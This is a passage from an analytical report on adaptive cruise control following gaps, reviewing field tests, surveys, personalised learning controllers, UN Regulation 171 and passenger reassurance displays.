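Above 55 mph, drivers covered 40% of their ACC miles at the shortest setting, 35% at the middle one and 25% at the longest. Drivers in their twenties tended to choose 1.1 seconds, those in their forties 1.5, and those in their sixties 2.1. Women were less likely than men to choose the longest setting.

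The researchers also grouped drivers by how fast and how closely they drove without ACC. For speeds above 55 mph, the table shows the share of each group's ACC miles driven at each gap setting and the share of the group's driving done with ACC on.

| Manual driving style | Drivers | 1.1 s | 1.5 s | 2.1 s | Miles with ACC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and close ("hunter/tailgater") | 25 | 71% | 24% | 5% | about 65% |
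| Fast but far back ("planner") | 19 | 23% | 24% | 53% | over 75% |
| Like the traffic around them ("flow conformist") | 29 | 44% | 46% | 10% | about 65% |
| Very cautious ("ultraconservative") | 20 | 8% | 54% | 38% | about 60% |
| A mixture of extremes ("extremist") | 15 | 19% | 49% | 33% | over 80% |

People who followed closely when driving without ACC mostly wanted ACC to follow closely too. The table shows shares of miles rather than of people, so a few long-distance drivers exaggerate the pattern. One planner drove 1,946 miles at the longest setting, 42% of the planners' miles at that setting, and one tailgater drove 2,111 miles at the shortest. The groups still differ clearly without these two people, but the share of tailgaters' miles driven at 1.1 seconds falls from 71% to 64%, and the share of planners' miles driven at 2.1 seconds falls from 53% to 40%.

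Most drivers regularly used only one or two of the settings, so the variety in the totals comes mainly from differences between drivers and much less from drivers changing the gap as conditions changed. Speed made some difference. Below 55 mph, the shortest setting accounted for only 22% of ACC miles and the middle one for 48%, though drivers covered few miles with ACC at those speeds.

### Did ACC make close followers keep back?

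All age groups kept longer gaps with ACC than without it. Above 55 mph, the most common time gap in manual driving was 0.8 seconds, and about a third of manual driving was at gaps shorter than ACC would keep. The researchers counted 25 tailgaters in manual driving and none with ACC on. They suggested that some of the tailgaters had been "converted" to a more relaxed style.

The shortest setting was 1.1 seconds, so a tailgater who used ACC had to keep at least that far back or hold the accelerator down. The change therefore reflects what the system allowed and is weak evidence of what these drivers wanted. Three of the 108 drivers asked for a setting shorter than the shortest available, and two asked for one longer than the longest. Recordings showed that the three had driven almost entirely at the shortest setting and the two almost entirely at the longest.

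The older drivers' choices are more informative because they tended to choose 2.1 seconds even though 1.1 and 1.5 were available. The difference between their ACC gaps and their manual gaps was also much larger than among younger drivers. This is evidence from real roads that some people want more room when the car keeps the gap. They had good reason to want it here because the car could barely slow itself down, so the difference may be smaller with an ACC that brakes.

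Two people who had a car for five weeks both said that ACC helped them keep a safer distance. In their first week with ACC, their most common time gap was 1.4 seconds, but by their fourth week they used the shortest setting almost exclusively. They may have learned to trust the system, or grown tired of other cars cutting in. Two drivers are too few to show how common this change is, but their experience suggests that drivers may not keep the gap they choose in the first few days.

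Letting drivers choose their own gap also affects other traffic. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of Intelligent Cruise Control System* (2001), an independent assessment of the same test, warned that settings of about two seconds could reduce road capacity. If every car were 4.5 metres long and travelled at 60 mph, one lane could carry about 2,800 cars an hour at gaps of 1.1 seconds, but about 1,600 at 2.1 seconds.

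### Liking ACC and using it

The Michigan drivers liked ACC very much. On scales from 1 to 7, their average ratings were 6.0 for how safe they felt with it and 5.8 for their willingness to buy it. About 5% said they were very uncomfortable with it and unlikely to use it again.

When drivers ranked manual driving, conventional cruise control and adaptive cruise control (ACC) by safety, most put manual driving first (its average rank was 1.4, against 2.0 for ACC). But they ranked ACC slightly ahead of manual driving for their own use (1.6 against 1.9). Many drivers therefore seem to have preferred a system they considered a little less safe than their own driving.

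The researchers think people liked ACC because it spares them constant small corrections. In manual driving, people moved the accelerator up and down about 1,000 times an hour, mostly without noticing. If this relief is the main reason people like ACC, drivers may tolerate a gap that is not quite right.

The answers about safety also depended on how the researchers asked. Of the 51 drivers who attended discussion groups, 23 said ACC was safer than driving manually and 11 said it was less safe, although drivers had rated manual driving as safer in the questionnaire. Those who came back for an evening discussion may have been keener on the system than those who did not.

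The discussion groups were divided on the gap settings. Fourteen people liked the settings as they were, ten thought they needed improvement, and seven wanted to adjust the gap continuously instead of in steps. Eight disliked the shortest setting or thought it unsafe, and another eight preferred it. On the questionnaire, drivers rated the usefulness of an adjustable gap at 5.9 out of 7. Drivers in their sixties gave it 6.2 and those in their twenties 5.1. This may be because the settings suited older drivers better, since many young drivers wanted to follow more closely than any of the three settings allowed.

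Between 35 and 85 mph, people used ACC for 53% of their miles when they had it, compared with 35% for conventional cruise control. Above 55 mph, individual drivers' use of ACC ranged from almost none to 98% of their miles, with a median of 77%. Novelty doesn't seem to explain the high average, because drivers who had ACC for four weeks used it for 56% of their miles in the first week and 54% in the last, although four weeks is a short part of a car's life.

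Drivers' comfort ratings for ACC had no visible relationship with how much they used it. Most ratings were high, which makes any relationship hard to detect, but the result is still a reason not to predict use from satisfaction scores. Speed, road type and the driver's age were all more clearly related to use.

Ten of the 25 tailgaters drove fewer than 100 miles with ACC. The researchers suspected that tailgaters used it less than some other groups because the shortest setting was too long for people used to following at 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. This explanation is plausible, and it is about the closest the Michigan test comes to showing that an unsuitable gap discourages use. But the very cautious drivers used ACC even less, although two of the settings suited them. Many of them didn't use conventional cruise control either, so they may prefer to drive themselves.

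### Buicks with brakes

General Motors led a later test, and the University of Michigan again collected and analysed the data. Over 12 months, 96 drivers from south-eastern Michigan covered 137,000 miles in 11 Buick LeSabres (NHTSA, *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test Report*, 2005). The cars had forward collision warning as well as ACC. Unlike the ACC in the Chryslers, this system could use the brakes, and it could slow the car at up to 0.3 g, about four times the earlier limit. Drivers could set the gap between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds.

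Drivers widely accepted ACC. Opinions of the collision warnings were mixed, largely because of false alarms. These results fit the Michigan test, and they show that the gentle, unobtrusive behavior of an early version was not the only reason people liked ACC.

Time gaps under one second were much rarer with ACC than in manual driving, especially on busy freeways. As with the Chryslers, this was bound to happen because the shortest ACC setting was one second. The difference largely disappeared in light traffic, where drivers had little reason to follow closely.

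Drivers also left longer gaps in manual driving on freeways and during the day when the collision warnings were on. Other equipment in the car can therefore change a driver's manual gap, so the gap is not a fixed trait that the car can simply measure and copy.

The drivers could adjust how early the warnings came, and how they did so may show how people treat gap settings. They changed the sensitivity most often in the first week the system was on and less often in the next two weeks, perhaps because they had found a setting they liked. The most sensitive setting was the most popular, and older drivers spent more time in it than other drivers did. If people treat gap settings the same way, they make most of their choices in the first few days, and a driver who doesn't find a good setting by then may never look again.

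### Gaps of 0.6 seconds at Berkeley

Sixteen drivers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried cooperative ACC, which links cars by radio. *Effects of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Traffic Flow* (Shladover, 2009) describes this work as a test of which following distances drivers choose. *Preferred Following Distance as a Function of Speed* (Federal Highway Administration, 2022) reports that the drivers had the gap set to 0.6 or 0.7 seconds 80% of the time.

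At 30 metres per second, those gaps are 18 and 21 metres. They are shorter than any setting in the two Michigan fleets or any that ISO 15622 allows for ordinary ACC. But they are close to the 0.8 seconds most common in manual driving in Michigan, so the Berkeley drivers may just have chosen the gaps many people already keep. A short gap also keeps other cars out. In the earlier Michigan test, drivers seldom cut into a space of less than about 15 metres, or half a second at freeway speed.

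The result is evidence that some people will accept very short gaps from a car, at least if they believe it reacts quickly. It's weak evidence about how many would, because only sixteen people took part and a few who drove a lot at short gaps could account for much of the 80% of driving time. It also doesn't show that these gaps are safe. Most drivers with a gap of 0.6 seconds crashed in the Federal Highway Administration's simulated emergency.

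### One gap, rated 804 times

In the Federal Highway Administration's 2022 study, researchers gave all drivers the same gap setting and asked what they thought of it, rather than recording which setting they chose. Twenty-four drivers from the Washington, D.C., area followed another car along a route of almost 50 miles on public roads, once with ACC and once manually. Half started with ACC and half without, so that practice would not favour either. The lead car drove at nine speeds, from 25 to 65 mph.

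The ACC in the 2012 sedan was always at its closest setting. Above 40 mph, it kept a time gap of about 1.4 seconds. Below that, it stayed about 24 metres back at any speed, presumably because the maker considered anything less too close. At 25 mph, 24 metres is a time gap of 2.1 seconds.

About once a minute, a researcher asked the driver to rate the gap on a five-point scale from too close to too far. After discarding ratings at gaps of more than 6 seconds, the team had 804:

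| Rating | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 584 | 73% |
| Too far | 137 | 17% |
| Too close | 83 | 10% |

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Study on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023), an official summary of the same experiment, reports a more favorable result, with nearly 80% of drivers consistently comfortable across speeds. The full study does not contain that figure. It may come from a chart of comfort at each speed, where most speeds did better than 45 mph, at which only 56% of ratings were "comfortable". Even on that reading the figure seems high, because if each of the nine speeds had supplied an equal share of the ratings, comfort at the other eight would have averaged about 75%.

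The summary also reports a share of ratings as if it were a share of drivers. Each person gave about 34 ratings, so 73% could mean that everyone was comfortable about three-quarters of the time, or that about three-quarters of the drivers were always comfortable and the rest never were. A driver who is never comfortable needs another setting, while one who is occasionally uncomfortable may only dislike how the car handles certain moments. Two or three drivers who objected every time could account for the 83 "too close" ratings.

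The researchers also left out a driver who strongly resisted using ACC. This is understandable in a study of gaps, but it is a problem when others cite the study as evidence of acceptance. If this driver had given 34 ratings, none of them "comfortable", the overall share of "comfortable" ratings would have fallen to 70%.

People rated the gap "too far" more often than "too close" (137 ratings to 83), but the "too close" ratings were more extreme. About 56 of the 83 "too close" ratings were at the end of the scale (6.9% of all ratings), compared with about 7 of the 137 "too far" ratings (0.9%). So most people who wanted a shorter gap were only mildly dissatisfied, while most objections to a gap that was too short were as strong as the scale allowed. Car makers who counted complaints without considering their strength would misjudge which mistake is worse.

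The researchers kept the system at its shortest gap setting and did not let drivers change it. An ordinary owner who found that gap too close could choose a longer one, but an owner who found it too far would have no shorter setting to choose.

The results also fit earlier evidence that gaps feel more critical in simulators. Drivers on these roads were mostly comfortable at 1.4 seconds, below the average comfort threshold that Siebert and colleagues found, though the methods differed.

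### Too far, but closer than their own

At 45 mph, close to a third of the ratings were "too far" and 15% were "too close", so no single gap could have pleased both groups. But when the same people drove manually at that speed, their comfortable gaps were on average slightly longer than ACC's. At 25 to 30 mph, ACC kept a longer gap than the drivers did, yet fewer of them complained that it was too far. This pattern is almost the opposite of what the manual gaps would predict.

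Averages may explain some of this. Suppose seven drivers in ten like to follow at 1.2 seconds and the other three at 2.2. Their average is 1.5 seconds, longer than the ACC's 1.4, but the seven would still find the ACC too far back and the other three would find it too close, as a minority did at 45 mph.

The manual gaps may also have differed from the gaps people preferred. For half of the measurements, the researchers recorded the gap at set points along the route and assumed the driver was comfortable with it. For the other half, they asked drivers to move up to the closest distance they thought safe and then drop back. Someone who has just dropped back, or who is still catching up after a bend, may be further behind than they would like. When the researchers compared the two drives, they also left out the ACC gaps that people had rated too close or too far.

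A third possibility is that people judge a gap differently when they are asked about it. The ACC kept about 24 metres at 25 mph, 28 metres at 45 and 41 metres at 65. Complaints that the gap was too far were especially common at 45 mph and above. Drivers may have been responding to the growing distance in metres, even if they allow for speed without thinking when they drive themselves. The earlier finding that drivers misjudge their own gaps makes this plausible, because someone who doesn't know that they usually leave 1.5 seconds can sincerely complain that the gap is too long when a car leaves 1.4.

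The road is less likely to explain the difference, at least between 40 and 45 mph, because the drivers covered most of the distance at both speeds on the same road in opposite directions. Chance is a more likely explanation, because the plan allowed for only four ACC ratings per driver at each speed, or 96 in all, and the study reports no statistical test of the drop at 45 mph.

The researchers conclude that designers should set gaps using objective measures of driving. But a car maker that used this study's manual gaps would make the gap slightly longer at 45 mph and presumably annoy more of the drivers who already thought it too long. For acceptance, drivers' opinions of a gap may matter more than the gaps they keep when driving manually, even when the two conflict.

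In the manual drives, the gap at which drivers were comfortable was only 0.35 to 0.39 seconds longer than the closest gap they considered safe, or about 10 or 11 metres at 65 mph. The difference in seconds hardly changed with speed. The Chryslers' settings were 0.4 and 0.6 seconds apart, so a driver who is comfortable at one setting may find the next one down closer than they think is safe. Finer steps could therefore be more useful than a wider range.

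### What surveys of drivers ask about

National surveys cover far more people than any of these tests, but their questions concern automation in general and provide almost no evidence on following distance. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) is based on responses from about 2,000 American drivers a year. The drivers watched a video about the levels of automation, then said which level they would be most comfortable owning, which would feel safest, and how much they trusted each level to prevent crashes.

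Partial automation (Level 2) was the most popular level. Between 20% and 26% of drivers preferred it, depending on the year, and the share rose over the period. More people came to see it as the safest level, and trust in it grew while trust in Levels 4 and 5 declined. Among 316 drivers who answered both early and late in the period, 53% of those who first preferred Level 2 still did, while 57% of those who first preferred Level 4 later preferred a lower level.

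These results do not show that people became happier with how cars follow. Respondents had to pick one level in the safety question, so Level 2's share can rise when people lose confidence in driverless cars, even if nobody feels safer at Level 2. The list of possible worries included malfunction, price, hacking, privacy, distraction and lack of control, but not the gap to the vehicle ahead. In 2025, 47% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at Level 2, and 33% about lack of control. A driver who thinks ACC follows too closely might have reported either concern, or neither.

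Many of these people may also never have used the systems they were judging. The AAA brief cites several studies which found that drivers often switch off Level 2 systems or stop using them, so people who prefer partial automation to the alternatives in a survey may still turn it off when they drive.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) also surveyed 3,466 people about ACC and lane centering. Buyers of new and used cars reported similar use of both systems and similar attitudes to them. New-car buyers thought they understood the systems better, but they did no better when tested. Both groups understood the systems only partly, which a survey relying on self-rated understanding would miss. Partial understanding matters for gap settings because a driver who doesn't know the gap is adjustable effectively has only one setting.

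The survey by Nordhoff and colleagues is closer to actual use because its respondents drove partially automated cars. But its statements about feeling safe, relaxed or anxious concerned the automation as a whole. A driver who felt anxious may have disliked the gap, the steering or the idea of a computer driving, and we can't tell from the answers which it was. The survey supports the general claim that perceived safety is associated with use, but it doesn't show how much perceived safety depends on distance.

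### Would an adjustable gap make people use ACC more?

We can be confident that people choose different gaps. The Michigan drivers were spread across all three settings, and their choices varied with age and with how they already drove. In Washington, with the same car at the same speed, some people complained that the gap was too long and others that it was too short. The drivers were all volunteers, and most had ACC for no more than a few weeks, but it's hard to see how that could create differences this large.

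There is good evidence that gaps that are too short lower comfort, because it includes the simulator experiments described earlier, such as the one by Saljoqi and colleagues. The evidence that gaps that are too long also lower comfort is weaker. It consists mostly of people saying that a gap is too long, which shows that they would prefer a shorter one but not that they enjoy the drive less. In Washington these complaints were mostly mild.

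The claim that adjustable settings make people accept or use ACC more has the weakest support. Drivers in Michigan said they found the adjustment useful, but people tend to approve of having a choice whether or not it changes what they do. The tailgaters' low use of ACC fits the claim, but the most cautious drivers used it even less, which doesn't fit. Every driver in both fleets could adjust the gap, so we don't know how much they would have used ACC with a single setting of, say, 1.5 seconds. Being able to adjust the gap may have made a large difference for a few people at the extremes and almost none for everyone else.

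The Federal Highway Administration's simulator experiment with cooperative ACC came closest to testing whether drivers are more willing to keep using a system when its gap suits them. The assigned gap suited some drivers and not others, but the experiment studied crash avoidance and did not compare the two groups' willingness to keep using the system. Most drivers also failed to avoid the crash, which would have affected any opinion they gave afterwards.

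To test directly whether a choice of gaps affects ACC use, researchers could lend people the same model of car, let a random half choose among several gaps, fix the gap at a middle value for the rest, and record how much each group used ACC over a few months. The test would need to be fairly large because people vary widely in how much they use ACC. A standard deviation of 25 percentage points in individual use is plausible given the Michigan figures. With that much variation, the researchers would need about 100 drivers in each group, nearly as many as took part in the whole Michigan test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points.

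## Fitting the gap to the driver, and how far that can go

Nobody has tested whether an adjustable gap makes people use ACC more, but designers still have to decide which gaps a car should keep. They can offer a few fixed settings, vary the gap with speed and visibility, have the car learn it from the driver, or let the driver choose a whole driving style.

### Fixed steps

If a driver wants a gap that falls between two settings, the nearer setting will be off by at most half the step between them. The Lincoln's longer settings were 1.5 and 2.3 seconds, so a driver who wanted 1.9 seconds would be 0.4 seconds off, or 12 metres at 30 metres per second. With seven evenly spaced settings from 1.0 to 2.2 seconds, any gap in that range would be within 0.1 seconds of a setting, or 3 metres at the same speed. For steady following, more settings could therefore do much of what a learning system does.

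The driver still has to find the right setting. In *An FPGA-Based Neuro-Fuzzy Sensor for Personalized Driving Assistance*, Mata-Carballeira, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues (2019) favour cars that adapt without the driver doing anything, because some drivers like choosing the gap themselves but others find the controls complicated. A fixed setting does have the advantage of being predictable.

### A gap that changes with speed and visibility

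Some cars already vary the time gap a little. The sedan in the Washington road study stayed about 24 metres back at low speeds, so its time gap was longer in slow traffic than on the motorway. A designer could vary the time gap across the whole speed range, but as speed rises, people tolerate shorter gaps while braking requires longer ones. Using whichever is longer, Siebert and Wallis's clear-weather threshold or the gap from the braking formula, gives 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h, 1.6 at 100 and 1.9 at 150. Impatient drivers would probably object most at the highest speeds, where the extra distance matters most.

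In thick fog, a longer gap can frighten drivers because they lose sight of the car ahead, so the curve should also reduce speed. Suppose a driver can see 35 metres. If the car responds in 1.0 second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance at speeds up to about 61 km/h. At 61 km/h, a gap of 1.5 seconds is 25 metres, so the car ahead remains visible. At 80 km/h, the same time gap would be 33 metres, close to the limit of what the driver can see.

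### How a car can learn from its driver

A learning system tries to infer the driver's preference from how they drive. *Gaussian Process-Based Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes one in detail. The team, from Vanderbilt University and Toyota, tested the system in a simulator as a form of ACC (Level 1).

The driver first follows a simulated car manually for 200 seconds. Ten times a second, the computer records the gap, the driver's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the acceleration the driver chose. Wang and colleagues found that 60 seconds of recording was enough to train a reasonable model.

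The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes predictions by comparing the present situation with recorded examples. It scores the similarity between two moments as

similarity = exp(−½ × [(difference in gap ÷ l₁)² + (difference in own speed ÷ l₂)² + (difference in lead speed ÷ l₃)²])

A score of 1 means the moments are identical. Training sets the three lengths l₁, l₂ and l₃, which determine how quickly the score falls as moments differ. For one driver they were 14.4 metres, 1.4 metres per second and 5.9 metres per second. A recorded moment with a gap 5 metres longer than now and a speed 1 metre per second higher would score 0.73. With the same difference in gap but a speed 3 metres per second higher, it would score only 0.09.

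The model outputs an acceleration, which is roughly a weighted average of the driver's accelerations at similar moments. It therefore learns how the driver speeds up and slows down as well as the gap they keep. Small errors in acceleration can add up to large errors in the gap, so training simulates the whole trip with the model in control and feeds the resulting gaps and speeds back into it.

When nothing in the recording resembles the present situation, the acceleration this method predicts drifts towards zero, and the car holds its speed. If the driver never encountered hard braking during those 200 seconds, this could happen just when the car ahead brakes hard.

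Wang and colleagues therefore added a safety filter, which changes the model's output as little as possible while keeping

gap > closing speed² ÷ (2 × 3)

where 3 metres per second squared is the hardest braking the filter allows. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the gap must be more than 6 metres. When the cars travel at the same speed, any gap above zero will do, so the filter does not set a minimum following distance.

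The filter guarantees safety only if the car ahead keeps its speed. Suppose the system has learned a gap of 0.5 seconds, or 15 metres at 30 metres per second, and the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Even if the filter applied its full braking at once, the cars would collide after about 3.2 seconds.

### Did drivers override it less?

Four people tried the system with their own model and two standard ACC controllers, without knowing which one was driving. Each trip lasted 200 seconds, and they pressed a pedal whenever they felt uncomfortable. The table shows the share of each trip they spent overriding the system. Braking counts as overriding here because the system resumed as soon as they released either pedal.

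| Driver | Learned from the driver | Standard controller 1 | Standard controller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6% | 4.9% | 12.5% |
| B | 5.6% | 16.6% | 29.7% |
| C | 11.3% | 23.5% | 67.1% |
| D | 2.1% | 4.7% | 23.6% |
| Average | 4.9% | 12.4% | 33.2% |

All four drivers overrode their own model least. On average, they spent 60% less time overriding it than they did the first standard controller, and 85% less than the second.

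The 85% figure is hardly a fair measure of personalisation, because the second controller could not keep up with the car ahead. Its equation had a desired speed of 30 metres per second, while the car ahead drove at between 25 and 35, so the controller was bound to fall behind whenever that car exceeded 30. Even behind a car travelling at a steady 28 metres per second, the equation settles at a gap of about 90 metres, or 3.2 seconds.

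The first controller was more reasonable, but it kept a gap of about 1.9 seconds at 30 metres per second and drivers could not shorten it. Driver B reported overriding when the car was falling behind and others might cut in. A button for a shorter gap might have dealt with that complaint just as well. The experiment did not include the comparison that matters, between a learned gap and an ordinary ACC on which each driver has picked a setting.

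Simpler models may also reproduce a driver's behaviour almost as well. Wang and colleagues fitted several models to one driver's recording and tested them on the part of the trip not used for fitting. The Gaussian process's predicted gap was typically off by about 5.0 metres, compared with about 6.4 metres for a simple controller based on a constant time gap. The simple controller reproduced the driver's acceleration slightly better.

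The experiment used a laptop and a gaming wheel, and drivers trained and tested their models behind a lead car with the same recorded speed profile. The consistent direction of the results is encouraging, but a test with four drivers on one repeated trip can't show how well the system would work on a new road.

### Learning from groups and from corrections

A car has no recording of a new owner's driving to learn from. Rosenfeld, Bareket and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Adapting Cars to their Drivers*, found that models of driver behaviour improved when they included demographic information and the type of driver. Their data came from the Buick field operational test, so this evidence is from ordinary driving with ACC. A car could use such a model's prediction as its initial gap setting and adjust it later.

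Mata-Carballeira and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their system uses recordings of everyday driving to sort drivers into three groups, then adjusts the group's typical gap to suit the individual within safe limits. They argue that engineers can check three group styles more easily than an unlimited number of individual ones. The classifier identified each group correctly more than 85.7% of the time, and the system calculated a personal time gap in 0.53 microseconds, but these figures don't measure whether drivers liked the result.

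Other designs keep learning after the driver has switched ACC on. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gaussian Process Regression-based Real-time Framework*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues criticise systems that rely only on past driving and propose using the driver's feedback in real time. A patent application, *Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control Based on Steady-State Operation* (2023), describes a system that, after the driver intervenes, waits until the car is driving steadily and then learns the preferred gap at that speed. The application does not show that the system is on sale or that it works well.

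Waiting for steady driving is sensible because drivers often intervene for reasons unrelated to the gap. If a system treated every press of the accelerator as a request to follow more closely, it would draw the wrong conclusion when a driver was only preparing to change lanes. Even steady driving is not always a reliable sign of preference, since heavy traffic can force a driver to follow steadily at a shorter distance than they like.

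### Choosing a whole driving style

A driving-style profile sets speed, acceleration, lane changes and following distance together. This is easier to explain than a list of separate settings, and few people know how many seconds of following distance they want. In *Adaptive Driving Agent*, Goldman, Harounian and colleagues (2020) built software that adjusts the automated driving style to each person. In three studies of simulated driving with 94 participants, it learned adjustments that reduced manual interventions.

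Drivers' preferences don't always fit a single profile. The "planners" in the first Michigan field test, for example, drove fast but kept well back. A brisk profile with a short gap would suit the tailgaters but annoy the planners, who would get the gap they wanted from a relaxed profile but not the speed. The students in the experiment by Basu and colleagues wanted a more defensive car in general but a bolder one for lane changes. A profile would probably work better if the driver could adjust the gap separately.

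Profiles also make complaints harder to interpret. When a driver switches from "brisk" to "relaxed", the manufacturer can't tell whether the gap was too short or the lane changes too frequent. A learning system that starts from profiles has the same problem.

### Should a car copy its driver?

The argument for matching the gap to drivers' preferences is that a cautious gap can't protect drivers who don't use the system. Mata-Carballeira and colleagues attribute the disappointing effect of driver assistance on crash rates to limited use, and think drivers reject these systems partly because conservative settings feel unnatural.

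Suppose a driver follows at 0.8 seconds without ACC. If ACC keeps a 1.8-second gap and the driver therefore uses it for only 30% of their miles, they still drive the other 70% at 0.8 seconds. If ACC keeps a 1.2-second gap and they use it for 80% of their miles, they drive only 20% at 0.8 seconds. With these invented figures, the 1.2-second gap does more to reduce close following. But if the driver used ACC for 60% of their miles at either setting, the 1.8-second gap would be safer. The argument for a shorter gap depends on how much a longer one reduces use, which nobody has measured.

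The argument also supports a compromise better than it supports exact copying. A system that copies the driver's 0.8-second gap adds no distance, however much they use it, though it might still follow more steadily or brake while the driver is looking away.

The case against copying drivers' following habits is that they are a poor guide to safety. People misjudge their own gaps, and those who follow closely showed no clear advantage in the Federal Highway Administration's simulated emergency. Mata-Carballeira and colleagues also write that copied behaviour needs safety checks because not everyone drives correctly. Copying may not give people what they want either, since many seem to prefer a larger gap when the car is driving.

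A driver may accept the risk of a short gap, but the people in the cars ahead and behind are also affected and have no say in it. With a response time of 2 seconds, each car using the simple controller described earlier enlarges the worst disturbance by 67% at a gap of 0.8 seconds and by 40% at 1.2 seconds. After three such cars, a swing of 1 km/h in the leader's speed becomes 4.6 km/h at the shorter gap and 2.7 km/h at the longer one. This effect on the people behind is the strongest reason not to leave the gap entirely to the driver, because even a perfectly informed driver has little reason to consider it.

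### Free choice above a floor

A sensible compromise is to let drivers choose, or let the car learn, any gap above a fixed minimum:

gap used = the larger of the learned gap and the floor

If the car has learned a 0.8-second gap for its driver but the minimum is 1.2 seconds, it keeps a 1.2-second gap. At 30 metres per second, that is 36 metres instead of 24.

If both cars brake equally hard, the longer gap gives the following car 1.2 seconds to respond instead of 0.8. This helps a driver who has to step in, since alert drivers take about 1 to 2 seconds to respond. But it adds little to what ACC can handle alone. If ACC responds after 1.0 second and brakes at up to 3 metres per second squared, it can avoid hitting a lead car that brakes to a stop at up to 3.1 metres per second squared, compared with 2.9 at the shorter gap.

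A floor of 1.2 seconds is therefore not safe in every emergency. It is stricter than ISO 15622, but far more lenient than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) with the cautious braking values used earlier.

The driver in the example would notice the extra 12 metres. Judging by the German drone footage, a typical driver changing lanes needs about 28 metres, so others are more likely to cut in at 36 metres than at 24. If the driver in the example holds the accelerator down to close the gap, the car returns to 24 metres and ACC will not brake. For someone who does this often, the floor could reduce safety.

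This conflict would be common, because so many people already follow more closely than the floor allows. The car should at least tell drivers when they have reached the minimum, so that they don't think the system has failed to learn. It should also stop treating their overrides as a reason to learn an even shorter gap.

The minimum gap should depend on braking and response times, not on what the average driver likes. It could also increase when the road is wet or the sensors are working poorly. Above that minimum, the driver's preference can safely have more influence, because the designer has already judged those gaps acceptable.

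### UN Regulation 171: a notice, not a minimum

International rules for partial automation (Level 2) currently take a milder approach. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, does not cover ACC on its own. Under the heading "safe headway assistance", it requires the system to help drivers comply with national rules on following distance. For cars and vans, the manufacturer can do this in either of two ways:

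- The car permanently shows the current gap setting while the system is active.
- When the driver first activates the system on a trip, the car tells them if the setting is below 2 seconds.

The paragraph sets no minimum gap. A car can meet this requirement by displaying the setting, whether it has learned a gap of 0.8 seconds or a minimum limit keeps the gap at 1.2 seconds.

The first option does not require the display to be in seconds. If a row of bars is enough, the display will do little for drivers who misjudge their gaps, because the shortest bar looks like a normal choice among several. The second option gives drivers a number to compare their gap with, but most settings on the cars described earlier are below 2 seconds, so many drivers would see the message on every trip and soon stop reading it. The message would also be the same for a gap of 1.9 seconds as for one of 0.8 seconds.

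UNECE leaves the gap to the car ahead largely to the person choosing the setting, but it does specify a distance for lane changes. When another vehicle is approaching from behind in the target lane, the system's design must aim to leave a gap of at least the distance that its own car travels in 1 second.

Regulators have amended these rules twice since 2024, mostly to allow more automation. The first series of amendments, binding from 26 September 2025, dealt with manoeuvres that the system starts itself and with hands-free driving (United Nations, 2025). It also added provisions on string stability (UNECE, 2024). These provisions matter for short gaps because they address the drivers further back, whom a dashboard notice does not protect.

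A second series followed in June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The summary in UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) lists safe headway assistance among its subjects but mentions no new threshold, and the late changes UNECE listed on 11 June do not change the headway rule. A separate proposal UNECE published in May would reword the notice about short settings in the original version of the regulation. The 2-second notice is best understood as the rule in the 2024 text, and newer versions may word it differently.

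During the discussions, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force chair replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems, and the working party chair invited countries to send safety data. The regulators evidently still had too little data on how these systems perform, which makes it harder to set a well-founded minimum gap.

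The United States has even less guidance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) identified deficiencies in Ford's partial automation and found an overall lack of federal guidelines for putting such systems into cars.

### Changing the feeling instead of the gap

If a gap is safe but feels too short, a designer can keep the gap and try to reassure the people in the car. Two experiments tested this on front-seat passengers. Like the user of an automated car, a passenger has no pedals, but has to trust a person instead of a machine.

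Ittner, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2023), in *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort*, tested five aids in a simulator with 40 passengers, eight for each aid. A driver followed another car on a motorway at gaps of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 seconds. In some scenes the car ahead braked suddenly from about 120 to 70 km/h. The table lists the gaps at which each aid significantly reduced discomfort.

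| Aid | Steady following | Sudden braking |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on the road showing whether the distance is safe | 0.6 s | 0.6 and 0.9 s |
| Button for telling the driver the gap is too short | 0.3 and 0.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Display of the driver's attention | none | 0.6 and 0.9 s |
| Bar showing the driver's usual gap | 0.3 s | none |
| Display of the driver's foot on the pedals | none | none |

With 30 comparisons, one or two of these nine results could easily be due to chance, but probably not all of them.

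The result for the safe-distance bar is rather alarming because it shows that a display can make people more comfortable at a plainly unsafe gap. The researchers told passengers that the bar would turn red if the driver could no longer react in time, then set the threshold at 0.3 seconds so that it always stayed green. At 120 km/h, a car travels 10 metres in 0.3 seconds, but an alert driver who takes 1.0 second to respond covers 33 metres in that time. A manufacturer could also keep the bar green by choosing a lenient threshold, and its customers might welcome it.

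The same idea worked less well on the road with a more realistic threshold. Ittner, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2021), in *User Evaluation of Passenger Assistance System Concepts on Public Highways*, took 19 nervous passengers on four autobahn rides each. The driver mostly used ACC (Level 1) at its shortest setting, 1.2 seconds. A strip of lights showed green at that distance, orange below it and red below 0.8 seconds. On another ride, passengers could also press a button to turn the green lights orange.

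The distance display alone did not significantly reduce discomfort, even in the situations people had found worst. Adding the button helped only in those situations, where average discomfort fell from 13.7 to 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 15. But that drop is based on seven ratings, which the researchers had grouped because they were extremely high on the ride without a display. Extreme ratings tend to be closer to average the second time. The lowest ratings rose in the later comparison for the same reason, or perhaps because the lights drew attention to a gap that people had not worried about.

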